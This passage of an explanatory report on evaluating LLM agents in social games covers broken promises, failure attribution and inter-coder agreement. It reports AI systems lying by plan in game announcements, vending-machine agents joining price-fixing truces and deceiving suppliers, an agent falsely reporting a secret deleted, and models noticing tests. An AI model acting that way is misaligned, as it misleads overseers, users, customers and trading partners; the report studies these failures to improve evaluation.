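Month 6 is excluded because the player promised nothing. In four of the other seven months, the catch differs from the announcement, so the rate of broken promises is 57 per cent. But in month 8 the player caught less than it announced, which harmed nobody. If "10" meant "at most 10", that month no longer counts as a broken promise, and the rate is three in seven, or 43 per cent. Month 7 counts as honest under either rule, although the catch was as damaging as in month 2.

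To separate lies from changes of mind, the investigator calculates the premeditated share:

broken promises in which the action followed a plan that differed from the announcement / all broken promises.

Only month 2 qualifies, so the share is one in four if month 8 counts as broken.

For month 3, the next step is to check what information the agent received between stating its plan and choosing its catch. If another player announced a catch of 25, the agent may have decided that the pond could no longer be saved. The investigator can rerun the month with that message changed to see whether the agent then follows its plan. Rerunning the month unchanged also helps, because some apparent changes of mind are due to chance.

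### Six games with announcements

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made such a count for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Five agents played each game for ten rounds. In every round, each agent first wrote down privately what it intended to do, what it would say and how it would react to the others. The agents then made public announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. Finally, each agent chose its action in private. Every announcement included a message and named a specific action, so the researchers did not need a model judge to work out what an agent had promised.

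After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated their trust in each co-player from 1 to 5. The scaffold put these ratings into the next round's planning prompt.

The researchers ran 20 ten-round games for each combination of model and game. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of announcements that agents broke. The figure in brackets is the premeditated share, calculated from the published breakdown of plans, announcements and actions.

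| Game | Rule for five players | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Everyone splits the bill; the expensive dish adds 5 in enjoyment and 1.2 to the diner's own share | 97 (100) | 27 (98) | 98 (100) |
| El Farol Bar | Going pays 10 if at most two go and −5 otherwise; staying home pays 0 | 49 (32) | 37 (74) | 99 (100) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Each catches 0 to 5 fish; all get nothing if the total exceeds 15 | 74 (54) | 54 (89) | 10 (28) |
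| Volunteer's Dilemma | A volunteer gets 0 and the others 1; everyone loses 5 if nobody volunteers | 29 (4) | 62 (44) | 66 (87) |
| Public goods | Each gives 0 to 5 tokens; the pot grows by half and everyone shares it equally | 26 (92) | 20 (92) | 88 (95) |
| Weakest Link | Each earns 3 × the lowest effort − 2 × own effort | 15 (76) | 0 (none) | 25 (75) |

Averaged over the 18 combinations, agents broke 49 per cent of their announcements, and in about 79 per cent of those cases they were following their private plan. Shi and colleagues stress that no model is simply honest or dishonest, and the table supports this. But they also write that the same model ranged from 0 to 98.6 per cent. No model had that range, as the 0 per cent is Claude's and the 98.6 per cent is Llama's.

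Claude's perfect record came in Weakest Link, where players gain little by lying. If everyone else makes an effort of 5, a player earns 5 by doing the same and earns less with any other effort. Claude's agents made an effort of 5 in every round. This shows that they could coordinate, but it is weak evidence of whether they would keep a promise when they could earn more by breaking it.

Unusually, most of the announcements GPT-5.2 broke in the Volunteer's Dilemma had matched its plan. An agent that offers to volunteer and then hears someone else offer can earn 1 instead of 0 by backing out. That would give it an obvious reason to change its mind, but several agents can reason this way at once. In the first round, 98 per cent of Llama's agents said they would volunteer and none did, so every player lost 5. Most of the promises Llama broke in this game had already contradicted its plan when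 it made them.

### What the prompts invited

The high premeditated shares should be interpreted with some caution. The planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggests to the agent that the answers may differ. The final prompt repeated the agent's private plan and called for its "ACTUAL action". An agent that tends to continue from its own earlier text would follow the plan more often with this reminder than without it. Removing the plan from the final prompt would test this. The plans are also generated text and may not reveal what determined the move.

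Shi and colleagues' formula for premeditation is looser than their definition in words. The formula counts every broken promise in which the plan differed from the announcement, so it would include month 5 in the pond table. The definition in words excludes that month because the catch of 14 did not follow the plan. The two give the same result in games with only two actions, but could differ in the three games where agents choose from a range of numbers.

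The prompt told agents to maximise their own payoff, so a profitable lie was consistent with their instructions, but some broken promises had no such motive. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT's agents usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 each. Llama's agents did the reverse and earned 2.99 each, almost the full 3 available when everyone orders cheaply. The two models broke their word about equally often, with opposite effects on the group. It is hard to see what Llama gained by announcing a selfish order it didn't intend to place, and the rate of broken promises doesn't explain it.

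### More honest, but not always more cooperative

To measure persistence, Shi and colleagues tracked the rate round by round. GPT's rate in the Diner's Dilemma never fell below 90 per cent, and Llama's in the El Farol Bar never fell below 95. Claude's rate in the Tragedy of the Commons fell from 95 to 41 per cent. GPT's rate in the Volunteer's Dilemma rose from 10 per cent to between 31 and 38 per cent, where it stayed from the fourth round onward.

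The steepest improvements came in the public-goods game. The average payoff in that game is 5 tokens plus half the average contribution, so we can calculate the average contribution from the average payoff.

| Model | Promises broken, first round | Last round | Average contribution, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 0.0 | 2.1 |
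| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 90% | 2.0 | 0.4 |

GPT's and Claude's agents both became almost entirely truthful, but only Claude's became more generous. GPT's agents had learned to announce that they would give nothing. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude's agents likewise ordered the expensive dish almost every time and, after the first round, usually said that they would. An evaluation should therefore report promise-keeping and cooperation separately, since either can improve without the other.

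The first-round figures may also exaggerate the agents' dishonesty in repeated play. The published prompts don't tell agents before the first round that more rounds will follow, so an agent could reasonably think its reputation didn't matter.

### Who gained in mixed groups

In other runs, Shi and colleagues put one or two agents of one model among agents of another. The largest effects of broken announcements appeared in the Diner's Dilemma. These are the average payoffs per round when the single agent announced first:

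| Group | The single agent earned | Each of the other four earned |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One GPT, four Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| One Claude, four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| One Claude, four GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A diner who orders the cheap dish while the other four order the expensive one earns −1.80, and each of the others earns 3.20. If the GPT agents always ordered the expensive dish, the Llama agent's average payoff of 0.82 means that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31 per cent of rounds. The same calculation gives about 52 per cent against Claude agents. When the Llama agent announced last, its payoff fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

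Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to a clash of conventions. They argue that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk, the game-theory term for messages that are free to send and not binding. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In all-Llama groups, agents heard one another announce the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one anyway, which a player that trusts announcements would not do. When one Llama played with four Claudes and announced first, Llama's orders matched Claude's announcements 55 per cent of the time, and Claude's orders matched Llama's announcements 80 per cent of the time.

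A match can also be a coincidence, since an agent that always orders the expensive dish will match every announcement of that dish. Researchers can test for this with scripted co-players that announce the cheap dish in half the games and the expensive one in the other half. An agent that relies on announcements will change its order depending on which dish they announce.

A payoff gap doesn't always mean that one agent exploited the others. In the El Farol Bar game, a single Claude agent among four Llamas earned 7.40 per round, while the Llamas earned 0.04. This gap is large, although Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in this game as minimal. But the Llamas also earned almost nothing in all-Llama groups, where they announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home, so Claude was taking an opportunity they had left unused.

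The results for groups with two minority agents may contain mislabelled columns. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, two Llama agents playing with three GPT agents earned 4.38 while the GPT agents earned 1.53, the reverse of the result with one Llama. In the El Farol Bar, Llama broke 98 per cent of its announcements when it played with one GPT agent but 43 per cent when it played with two. GPT's rate rose from 44 to 93 per cent between the same two groups. Someone should check these results against the logs before drawing conclusions from them.

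### Predicting a partner and ignoring the prediction

An agent can also fail to act on its own beliefs. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., posted in 2023 and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) documented an early case in the experiment mentioned earlier, where GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option in Bach or Stravinsky.

One of GPT-4's partners was a script that alternated between the two options. To check whether GPT-4 had detected the pattern, the researchers also asked it to predict the partner's next move. It learned to predict the alternation correctly but did not use this knowledge when choosing its own move. When the researchers asked it to predict first and then choose, it began to alternate with the partner.

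Selfishness is a poor explanation for the original behaviour. Suppose a player scores 10 points for a match on its preferred option, 7 for a match on the other and 0 for a mismatch. If its partner alternates between the two, a player that always picks its favourite averages 5 points per round, while one that follows the partner averages 8.5. Holding out might make sense against a partner that could give in, but this one follows a fixed script.

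The prediction step is therefore a test as well as a possible remedy. If an agent predicts wrongly, it has misread its partner. If it predicts correctly but doesn't act on the prediction, the fault is in how it uses its beliefs to choose a move. The experiment doesn't show that current models have the same gap between prediction and action.

### Writing the plan as code

A private plan in ordinary language can be interpreted in more than one way. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* removes much of this ambiguity by having a model describe its strategy in words and then translate the description into a Python program, which plays the game without further calls to the model. The researchers generated 9,216 programs with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, asking for half of the strategies to serve the group and half to serve the player.

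An investigator can read such a program before it plays and can test it on every situation it might meet. In a four-player game, between zero and three of the other players cooperate each round. Over seven rounds, this produces

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁶ = 5,461

possible histories at the moments when the program must choose. The researchers ran every program through all of them, 30 times each because some programs make random choices.

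In tests across all three games, the requested attitude, group-minded or selfish, made the least difference to the behaviour of Gemini's programs. In a further simulation, users copied the model and attitude of peers who earned more. Larger groups settled on mostly selfish programs, with poor results for everyone.

The code can still differ from the description. The researchers rejected programs that crashed but kept those with faulty logic, because such faults are part of how a model behaves. Suppose the description says "cooperate if at least half the group cooperated last round", but the program tests for more than half. If exactly two players in a group of four cooperated, the program defects when it should cooperate. From the moves alone, this looks like a departure from the plan, but the code shows that the comparison was written incorrectly.

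The method cannot fully replace watching agents play, because the programs made no promises and a model that writes a cautious strategy in advance may act differently when it chooses each move during a conversation.

### Claims of finished work

The fourth comparison, between what agents report and the actual state of the system, matters most when agents do real tasks. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., February 2026) gave agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own computers, and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. Several agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

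In one case, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting it, so it reset its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone, though the message was still in the mailbox. The agent may have believed its report, but anyone who relied on it would still have been misled, and could have found the error only by checking the mailbox.

Some agents also made promises they had no way to keep. One repeatedly said it was done responding, then answered the next person who addressed it. If a scaffold calls the model for every new message and expects a reply, the model cannot keep a promise to stay silent. Before calling such a promise a lie, the investigator should check whether the scaffold offers a way to keep it, because if it doesn't, the agent's mistake was to make the promise.

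These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often, because they come from a small number of agents that researchers were trying to make fail.

### Price truces between vending machines

The comparisons are harder to judge when the promise itself is improper. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, in which a model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine and has a year to make as much money as it can. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location.

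The July 2026 Arena matched Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The models could email one another under human pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one.

Сизов (2026) describes one of these truces in a Ukrainian report, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*. The models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it. When Opus then matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty.

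The speed of Sol's cut suggests that Sol planned it when proposing the truce, but we would have to check what Sol wrote beforehand to know. Opus's cut was retaliation, and the reported totals should list retaliation separately from first breaches, but they don't.

The totals also leave out how many truces each agent joined. An agent that broke 11 of 40 truces would have a higher total than one that broke two of two, but it would have kept most of its promises.

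The instruction to make money doesn't clearly forbid breaking a truce. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day from the cheapest machine, or 10 from each of the three when prices are equal. At $2.15, each seller makes $6.50 a day. A seller that cuts its price to $2.14 makes $19.20 a day until the others respond. But the cut may be a poor choice over a full year. If it starts a price war that ends at $1.60, each seller makes $1 a day, and after three days the first to cut is worse off than if it had kept the truce. An agent that breaks a truce therefore breaks its promise, but it may still be following the instruction to make money.

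The published balances aren't enough to tell which it was. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but Andon Labs later listed that amount as Opus 5's average when playing alone. A Japanese summary by TechFeed gives the Arena balances as about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. If those figures are right, Opus 5 broke the most truces and came second.

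Keeping the truces would not have been good behaviour either, because they were price-fixing agreements among the three sellers, and customers would have paid less without them. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. An agent that refuses to join such an agreement has no promise to break and treats customers better than one that joins and keeps its word, but an evaluation that rewarded only promise-keeping would favour the agent that joined.

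Anthropic says its model Opus 5 is its most aligned to date, based on the company's own automated behavioural audit. This is compatible with the Arena results, because a model's average over many kinds of test can improve even if it behaves badly in a particular competitive setting.

A count of truces can miss deception, as the September run shows. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude, so they had no price agreements to break. But all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. To catch this deception, an investigator has to compare the agents' emails with the invoices, payments and delivery records.

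## Checking that the diagnosis is reliable

An investigator can check an invoice to see whether an agent paid its supplier, but has to judge whether the agent was selfish, confused or distracted, and two people who read the same transcript may disagree. Before acting on a diagnosis, the investigator should check that other readers would reach the same one, and that the behaviour came from the agent and not from some feature of the test.

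### From transcripts to labels

A codebook is a list of labels with rules for applying them. For the pond example, it might look like this:

| Label | Apply it when | Do not apply it when |
|---|---|---|
| Goal loss | The agent worked for the group's catch earlier and now pursues something else | It still works for the catch but gets a sum wrong |
| Short-term defection | The agent takes more than the safe catch, and its earlier text shows that it knew the limit | It states a wrong limit and keeps to it |
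| Inconsistency | The catch differs from what the agent announced or planned | It announced nothing and wrote no plan |
| Cannot tell | The transcript lacks the text needed to decide | Another label clearly fits |

Without the last label, coders would have to guess. Coders can also give one transcript several labels. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which classifies what goes wrong when agents discuss a problem, allows this because several causes can interact in the same failure.

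Two people then label the same transcripts independently. They should not see the score, the model's name or the prompt version, because someone who knows that the pond collapsed will look for something to blame.

Suppose the coders mark 100 transcripts as selfish or not selfish:

| | Coder B: selfish | Coder B: not selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: selfish** | 20 | 10 |
| **Coder A: not selfish** | 10 | 60 |

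They agree on 80 transcripts, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each coder uses "selfish" 30 times. If they handed out the labels at random, both would say "selfish" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both would say "not selfish" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so they would agree 58 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders achieved:

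κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, 0.52 is moderate agreement, below the 0.61 to 0.80 range that counts as substantial. Both coders called 20 of the transcripts selfish, but for another 20, only one coder did. The estimate is also rough because there are only 100 transcripts, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.71.

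Raw agreement is most misleading when a failure is rare. If two coders each label five of 100 transcripts selfish, with only one in common, they still agree on 92 transcripts, but kappa is 0.16. Investigators should report kappa separately for each label. If kappa is low, the coders can discuss their disagreements and rewrite the rules, but they should test the new rules on fresh transcripts.

### A codebook for failed teams

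In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used 150 transcripts to build MAST, a codebook of 14 failure modes for teams of agents that write software, solve mathematics problems and do general assistant work. To test the definitions, experts labelled five transcripts at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording between rounds. They reached a kappa of 0.88. When people applied MAST to systems that had not been used to develop it, kappa was 0.79, which is a better guide to what a new user can expect.

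| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Drifting from the task, withholding information, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Checking the work | 24% | Stopping too early, checking badly or not at all |

The three examples in the middle row resemble goal loss, withholding and inconsistency. Drifting from the task made up 7.4 per cent of all failures, withholding information less than 1 per cent, and acting against one's own reasoning 13.2 per cent. But these teams worked on shared tasks, not social games, so the shares are weak evidence of how often agents defect when they have payoffs of their own. The list also doesn't include greed. The high kappa doesn't apply to social games either, because coders can see that an agent repeated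 a step but have to infer that it was selfish.

A codebook made for one kind of office or coding work may not fit even another kind of such work. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) proposes its own taxonomy, based on published research and on problems that developers reported on GitHub. Of 50 randomly chosen failures from that material, 39 did not fit any MAST category. An investigator who borrows a codebook should count how many transcripts fit none of its labels.

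### Which agent, and at which step

Labelling a problem doesn't show where it began. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a model judge could find the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts labelled 184 failed runs in which teams of agents had tried to answer practical questions using tools such as a web browser. Each expert was unsure about between 15 and 30 per cent of their labels.

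GPT-4o then read the logs in three ways. The accuracy figures below are averages over two types of agent team and over conditions with and without the correct answer to the original question. The token counts come from the longer logs of a hand-built team.

| How the judge read the log | Found the agent | Found the step | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| By repeatedly choosing the half with the error | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |
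| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | – |

The best result for steps was less than three percentage points better than guessing. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero. They did better in aggregate, since each identified which agent in the hand-built team caused the most failures. A judge that is wrong about individual games may therefore still show which role to examine first.

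Some of the errors arose because the logs contained what agents had written but not everything they had read. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with the full prompts and a description of each system. Their judge identified the agent at fault in 66 per cent of runs and the faulty step in 30 per cent. Without the prompts and descriptions, those figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. Letting the judge rerun parts of the game raised step accuracy only slightly, to 33 per cent. Saving every prompt seems to be the easier improvement, and it also shows whether an agent had the relevant facts when it moved.

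Different agents can be responsible for the same failure under the two benchmarks' definitions. Suppose Ana wrongly tells the group that 14 fish each is safe, and Ben, whose job is to check such figures, doesn't correct her. Under the definition used by Zhang and colleagues, Ana made the decisive error, because correcting her figure would have saved the pond. Chen and colleagues would blame Ben, because the group could still have recovered until he failed to do his job. A codebook needs to specify which definition applies.

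Experts disagree about which steps are faulty, as well as about definitions. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered faulty in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent and only one marked 56.1 per cent. For example, one expert might object to an agent searching the web before writing code, while another considers either order acceptable.

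In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made model judges look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. When they ranked steps by how many experts had marked them, the model judges' rankings were much closer to the experts' than random rankings were. The criticism is fair, but a step that only one expert marked may reflect either a legitimate difference of opinion or a slip. Having the same experts mark some runs again after a few weeks would help tell these apart.

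Newer results on the original 184 runs are better but still modest. In *DeFA* (2026), judges that read one step at a time identified the right agent in 41 to 47 per cent of runs and the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent. They came within three steps about 60 per cent of the time, but that margin is generous because many logs have ten steps or fewer.

Researchers can avoid arguments about the right answer by planting the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a benchmark called Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted a mistake into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed. But planted mistakes can leave traces that give them away, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such traces in Who&When Pro. In another benchmark, which mixes planted and natural failures, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall. The classifier did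 better than GPT-4.1 on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones, so their ranking depended on the proportion of planted errors.

Planted errors are still useful for testing a judge in a social game. The investigator could delete the goal from one agent's prompt halfway through the pond game and see whether the judge reports goal loss. But the test set should also include natural failures labelled by people, because a judge may learn to spot the deletion without learning to recognise goal loss.

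### Word patterns, judges and people

| Method | What it tends to miss | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | Negation, unusual phrasing, and agents that act without stating a motive | Almost nothing once someone has written the patterns |
| Model judge | Failures that read like normal conversation, and the exact step in a long log | About 17,000 to 88,000 tokens per log in the tests by Zhang and colleagues |
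| Human coder | Details in long transcripts | About 25 minutes per log for each coder |

The figure for human coders comes from two studies. Zhang and colleagues' experts spent 84 hours on 184 runs, and In and colleagues' experts each spent about 115 hours on 289. At these rates, two people would need more than 80 hours to label 100 transcripts.

Searching for word patterns takes little enough computing to run on every transcript, but the search for bargaining language in o3's private thoughts showed how easily the same pattern can match both a plan to withhold and a promise not to. Most failures also leave no obvious phrase or error message to search for. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that about 75 per cent of failures in the teams it tested were silent, meaning the system finished normally and returned a plausible but unusable answer.

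Model judges handle context better, and they agree more closely with human labels when given worked examples. The judge tested by Cemri and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.77 against human labels with examples in its prompt and 0.58 without them. No such figure exists for the judge that rated agents' traits in the Concordia Contest.

A judge can still miss many failures. In *MASIF* (2026), two people audited 45 transcripts that Gemini 3.1 Pro had already labelled and found 21 more failures. Only five of the 21 were found by both auditors, so people were missing failures too. People also find longer runs harder to diagnose. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical error in failed runs. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120 steps.

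A sensible compromise is to have a judge label every transcript and two people label a random sample. The sample must include transcripts the judge passed as clean, since nobody would otherwise discover what it missed. The investigator can then correct the judge's total:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Suppose the judge flags 14 per cent of games as selfish. The human sample shows that it catches 80 per cent of selfish games and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. The true share is then (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 6 per cent, and two out of three flagged games are false alarms. We can use a judge with those error rates to estimate how common selfishness is, but we shouldn't trust its verdict on a single game.

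### Whether the stated reason caused the move

Even when coders agree perfectly about what an agent wrote, the text may not explain what it did. Cobben and colleagues collected 12,255 pieces of written reasoning from four models and had a model judge sort them by type. The judge's agreement with the two experts was 0.74 and 0.72, close to the 0.79 agreement between the experts. When the outcome was best for the group, talk of maximising one's own payoff was 27 percentage points less common, and talk of the total benefit to everyone was 21 points more common.

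Like the word counts of Liu and colleagues, this shows that the reasoning predicts the outcome, but not that it caused it. Two earlier experiments give some causal evidence. GPT-4 began to take turns when researchers made it predict its partner's move first, and GPT-4o contributed far less after writing 15 reasoning steps. Writing before a move can therefore change the move, but neither result shows that an agent acts for the reason it gives.

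A model's written explanation can also leave out a cause of its choice. In the coordination games of Cobben and colleagues, the order of the options influenced some choices. If a model chose an option partly because it was listed first but justified the choice only by the option's content, its explanation would be incomplete.

An investigator can test a stated reason by changing the fact it refers to. Suppose an agent writes, "I'm taking 18 because Ben took 18 last month." The investigator copies the game, changes Ben's catch to 10 and reruns the move 20 times with each figure. If the agent takes 18 equally often in both versions, Ben's catch was not the reason. The investigator can also change something the agent never mentions, such as the order of the options. If the move changes, the explanation was incomplete. These tests don't depend on the agent's explanation being honest, and they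 can be used on models whose reasoning is hidden.

### Rival explanations

A reliable label can still identify the wrong cause if the test itself produced the behaviour. Six possibilities are worth ruling out before blaming the agent.

| Rival explanation | Check | The diagnosis is doubtful if |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the story | Tell the same game as several different stories | The failure appears in only some of them |
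| Recall of a famous game | Keep the familiar layout but change the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong | The agent still gives the textbook answer |
| Order of the options | Shuffle them between runs | The choice follows the position |
| Too few runs | Repeat whole games and report an interval | The interval includes the rate for a normal agent |
| Malformed output | Count unreadable replies separately | The failure disappears without them |
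| Noticing the test | State in half the runs that this is a test | The agent behaves differently when told |

The wording of a scenario can have a large effect on a model's choices. Cobben and colleagues presented their scenarios as prose and then added explicit payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which two players head for a collision and each wants the other to swerve, the share of choices that were best for the group then fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, and the share that fitted a Nash equilibrium rose by 7.7. Choices that were best for the group fell by 15 to 30 points for some models, including the GPT-5 family and Gemini 3 Flash, but hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

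When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs, models defected in about 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. With the story, they had cooperated in 47 per cent. So a model that usually defects in an abstract game may behave quite differently when the same choice concerns weapons or medicine.

Recall may be part of the reason, because a bare table of payoffs is also easier to recognise as the prisoner's dilemma. The public-goods test with a multiplier of 5 would reveal a recited answer. For a similar test in a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, the investigator could lower the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2, raise the lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to 1 and lower the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 0. Cooperating then gives a higher payoff than defecting, by 3 to 2 if the other player cooperates and by 1 to 0 if the other player defects.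 An agent that still defects is probably reciting a learned answer or has misread the table.

Option order is easy to control, yet several of the public-goods results came from prompts that always listed cooperation first. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost 3 to 6 points, well below the average loss. Newer models may be less sensitive to option order, but it still affects them.

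The number of runs matters most in long games, where one chance defection can change the rest of the game. The fishery experiments usually used five runs, and an agent that succeeds only 55 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all five. An investigator needs about 95 games with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in success from 60 to 40 per cent. Counting the rounds within a game as separate runs would exaggerate the evidence, because each round depends on the ones before it.

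Single decisions are more stable. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 models five times on each of 278 scenarios, 92 per cent of the choices matched the model's most common choice for that scenario.

Malformed output can look like selfishness if the software records an unreadable reply as a contribution of zero. Cobben and colleagues count unreadable replies as failures to choose the best outcome for the group, which is reasonable for a safety score but doesn't help with diagnosis. Formatting errors can cause many of the failures in small models. *MASLab* (2025) ran a multi-agent system called AgentVerse on Qwen-2.5-14B and found that these errors caused 53 per cent of its failures on one set of questions and 57 per cent on another.

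A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Cobben and colleagues used a model to search the reasoning of ten models for signs that they had noticed the test and changed their behaviour to pass it. It found such signs in 0.34 per cent of samples on average, and in no more than 2 per cent for any model. This is reassuring only if models write down such suspicions. Telling the agent that it is being tested avoids that assumption. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change when it is told, it probably doesn't matter much whether it had already guessed.

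### From the game to the workplace

A diagnosis can pass all these checks and still apply only to the game. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give guidance to organisations that control all the agents they deploy. Their guidance covers six kinds of failure, including conflicts between individual and group interest, so the conflicts in these games matter in such organisations too. But Reid and colleagues warn that testing before deployment has fundamental limits, because scientific understanding of how language models behave is still poor.

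The central concept is validity, which means that an assessment should measure what it claims to measure, give consistent results and match what happens in the real world. Kappa measures agreement between coders, which is only part of consistency. Two coders can consistently apply a label that has nothing to do with how the agent will behave at work.

Social games are simpler than work in ways that could change the result. The pond has one resource, a known growth rate and a catch that everyone can count. Agents sharing a company's computing capacity would face changing demand, unclear priorities and colleagues who can overrule them. They would probably also interact with different models. In the scenarios of Cobben and colleagues, scores were 6 points lower on average when a model played with other models instead of a copy of itself.

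Reid and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence and exposing the agents to real consequences in stages. In the computing example, the company could start with a simulation, then replay last month's requests and compare the agents' allocations with what the staff needed. Next, the agents could make recommendations that a person approves, and after that control a small part of the capacity. At each stage, the investigator should check whether the failure seen in the game appears again and whether it responds to the same changes. For example, an agent that overfished because it couldn't calculate regrowth may still allocate computing time well, because leaving processor hours unused doesn't produce more of them later.

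## Choosing a remedy and testing it

A sound diagnosis narrows the choice of remedy. If an agent defects because defecting earns it more, reminding it of its goal won't help much. A new payment scheme won't help an agent that can't work out how fast the fish stock regrows.

| Diagnosis | Remedy to try first | What else the remedy may change |
|---|---|---|
| Goal loss | Repeat the goal just before each move, or shorten the history | The reminder may hint at the move the designer wants, and a shorter history also removes old defections |
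| Poor execution | Give the agent a step-by-step protocol or the figure it lacks, such as the safe catch | A step such as "answer every request" also tells an unwilling agent to help |
| Short-term defection | Change the payoffs, or let the players make an agreement that the software enforces | The terms show a confused agent which move the designer favours |
| Inconsistency | Compare each move with the agent's plan and promises before carrying it out | The agent gets a second chance to think about the move |

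The check for inconsistency is simple to build. If an agent in the pond example announces a catch of 10 and then submits 18, the software returns both figures and prompts the agent either to keep to 10 or to tell the others about the 18 first. The agent needs the second option because it may have a good reason to change its mind. An agent can still pass the check by announcing a selfish move, as GPT-5.2 learned to do in the public-goods game of Shi and colleagues.

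### What an improvement proves

A successful remedy does not prove that the diagnosis was right, because most remedies act on more than one cause. The sharing bonus that Yadav and colleagues offered was meant for unwilling agents, yet it also led o3 to finish more of its own work. The universalisation sentence in GovSim contained both a moral idea and the size of the safe catch.

A short calculation shows how little an improvement can prove. Suppose an investigator thinks an agent is equally likely to have lost its goal or to have misread the rules. A reminder would cure 80 per cent of agents that had lost their goal. It would also cure 60 per cent of those that had misread the rules, because it mentions the twelve-month horizon and prompts them to recalculate. If the agent improves, the probability of goal loss is

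(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57,

which is barely more than the 0.5 the investigator started with. If the reminder would have cured only 10 per cent of agents that had misread the rules, the probability would be 0.89. A remedy that only one diagnosis predicts will work is therefore more informative than one that helps almost everybody.

Investigators can get better evidence about their diagnoses by trying each remedy on agents with different diagnoses. If reminders mainly help agents labelled as having goal loss, and contracts mainly help those labelled as defectors, the labels probably correspond to different causes. If both remedies help both groups equally, they may still be worth using, but the result doesn't support the diagnoses.

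### Four ways to make cooperation pay

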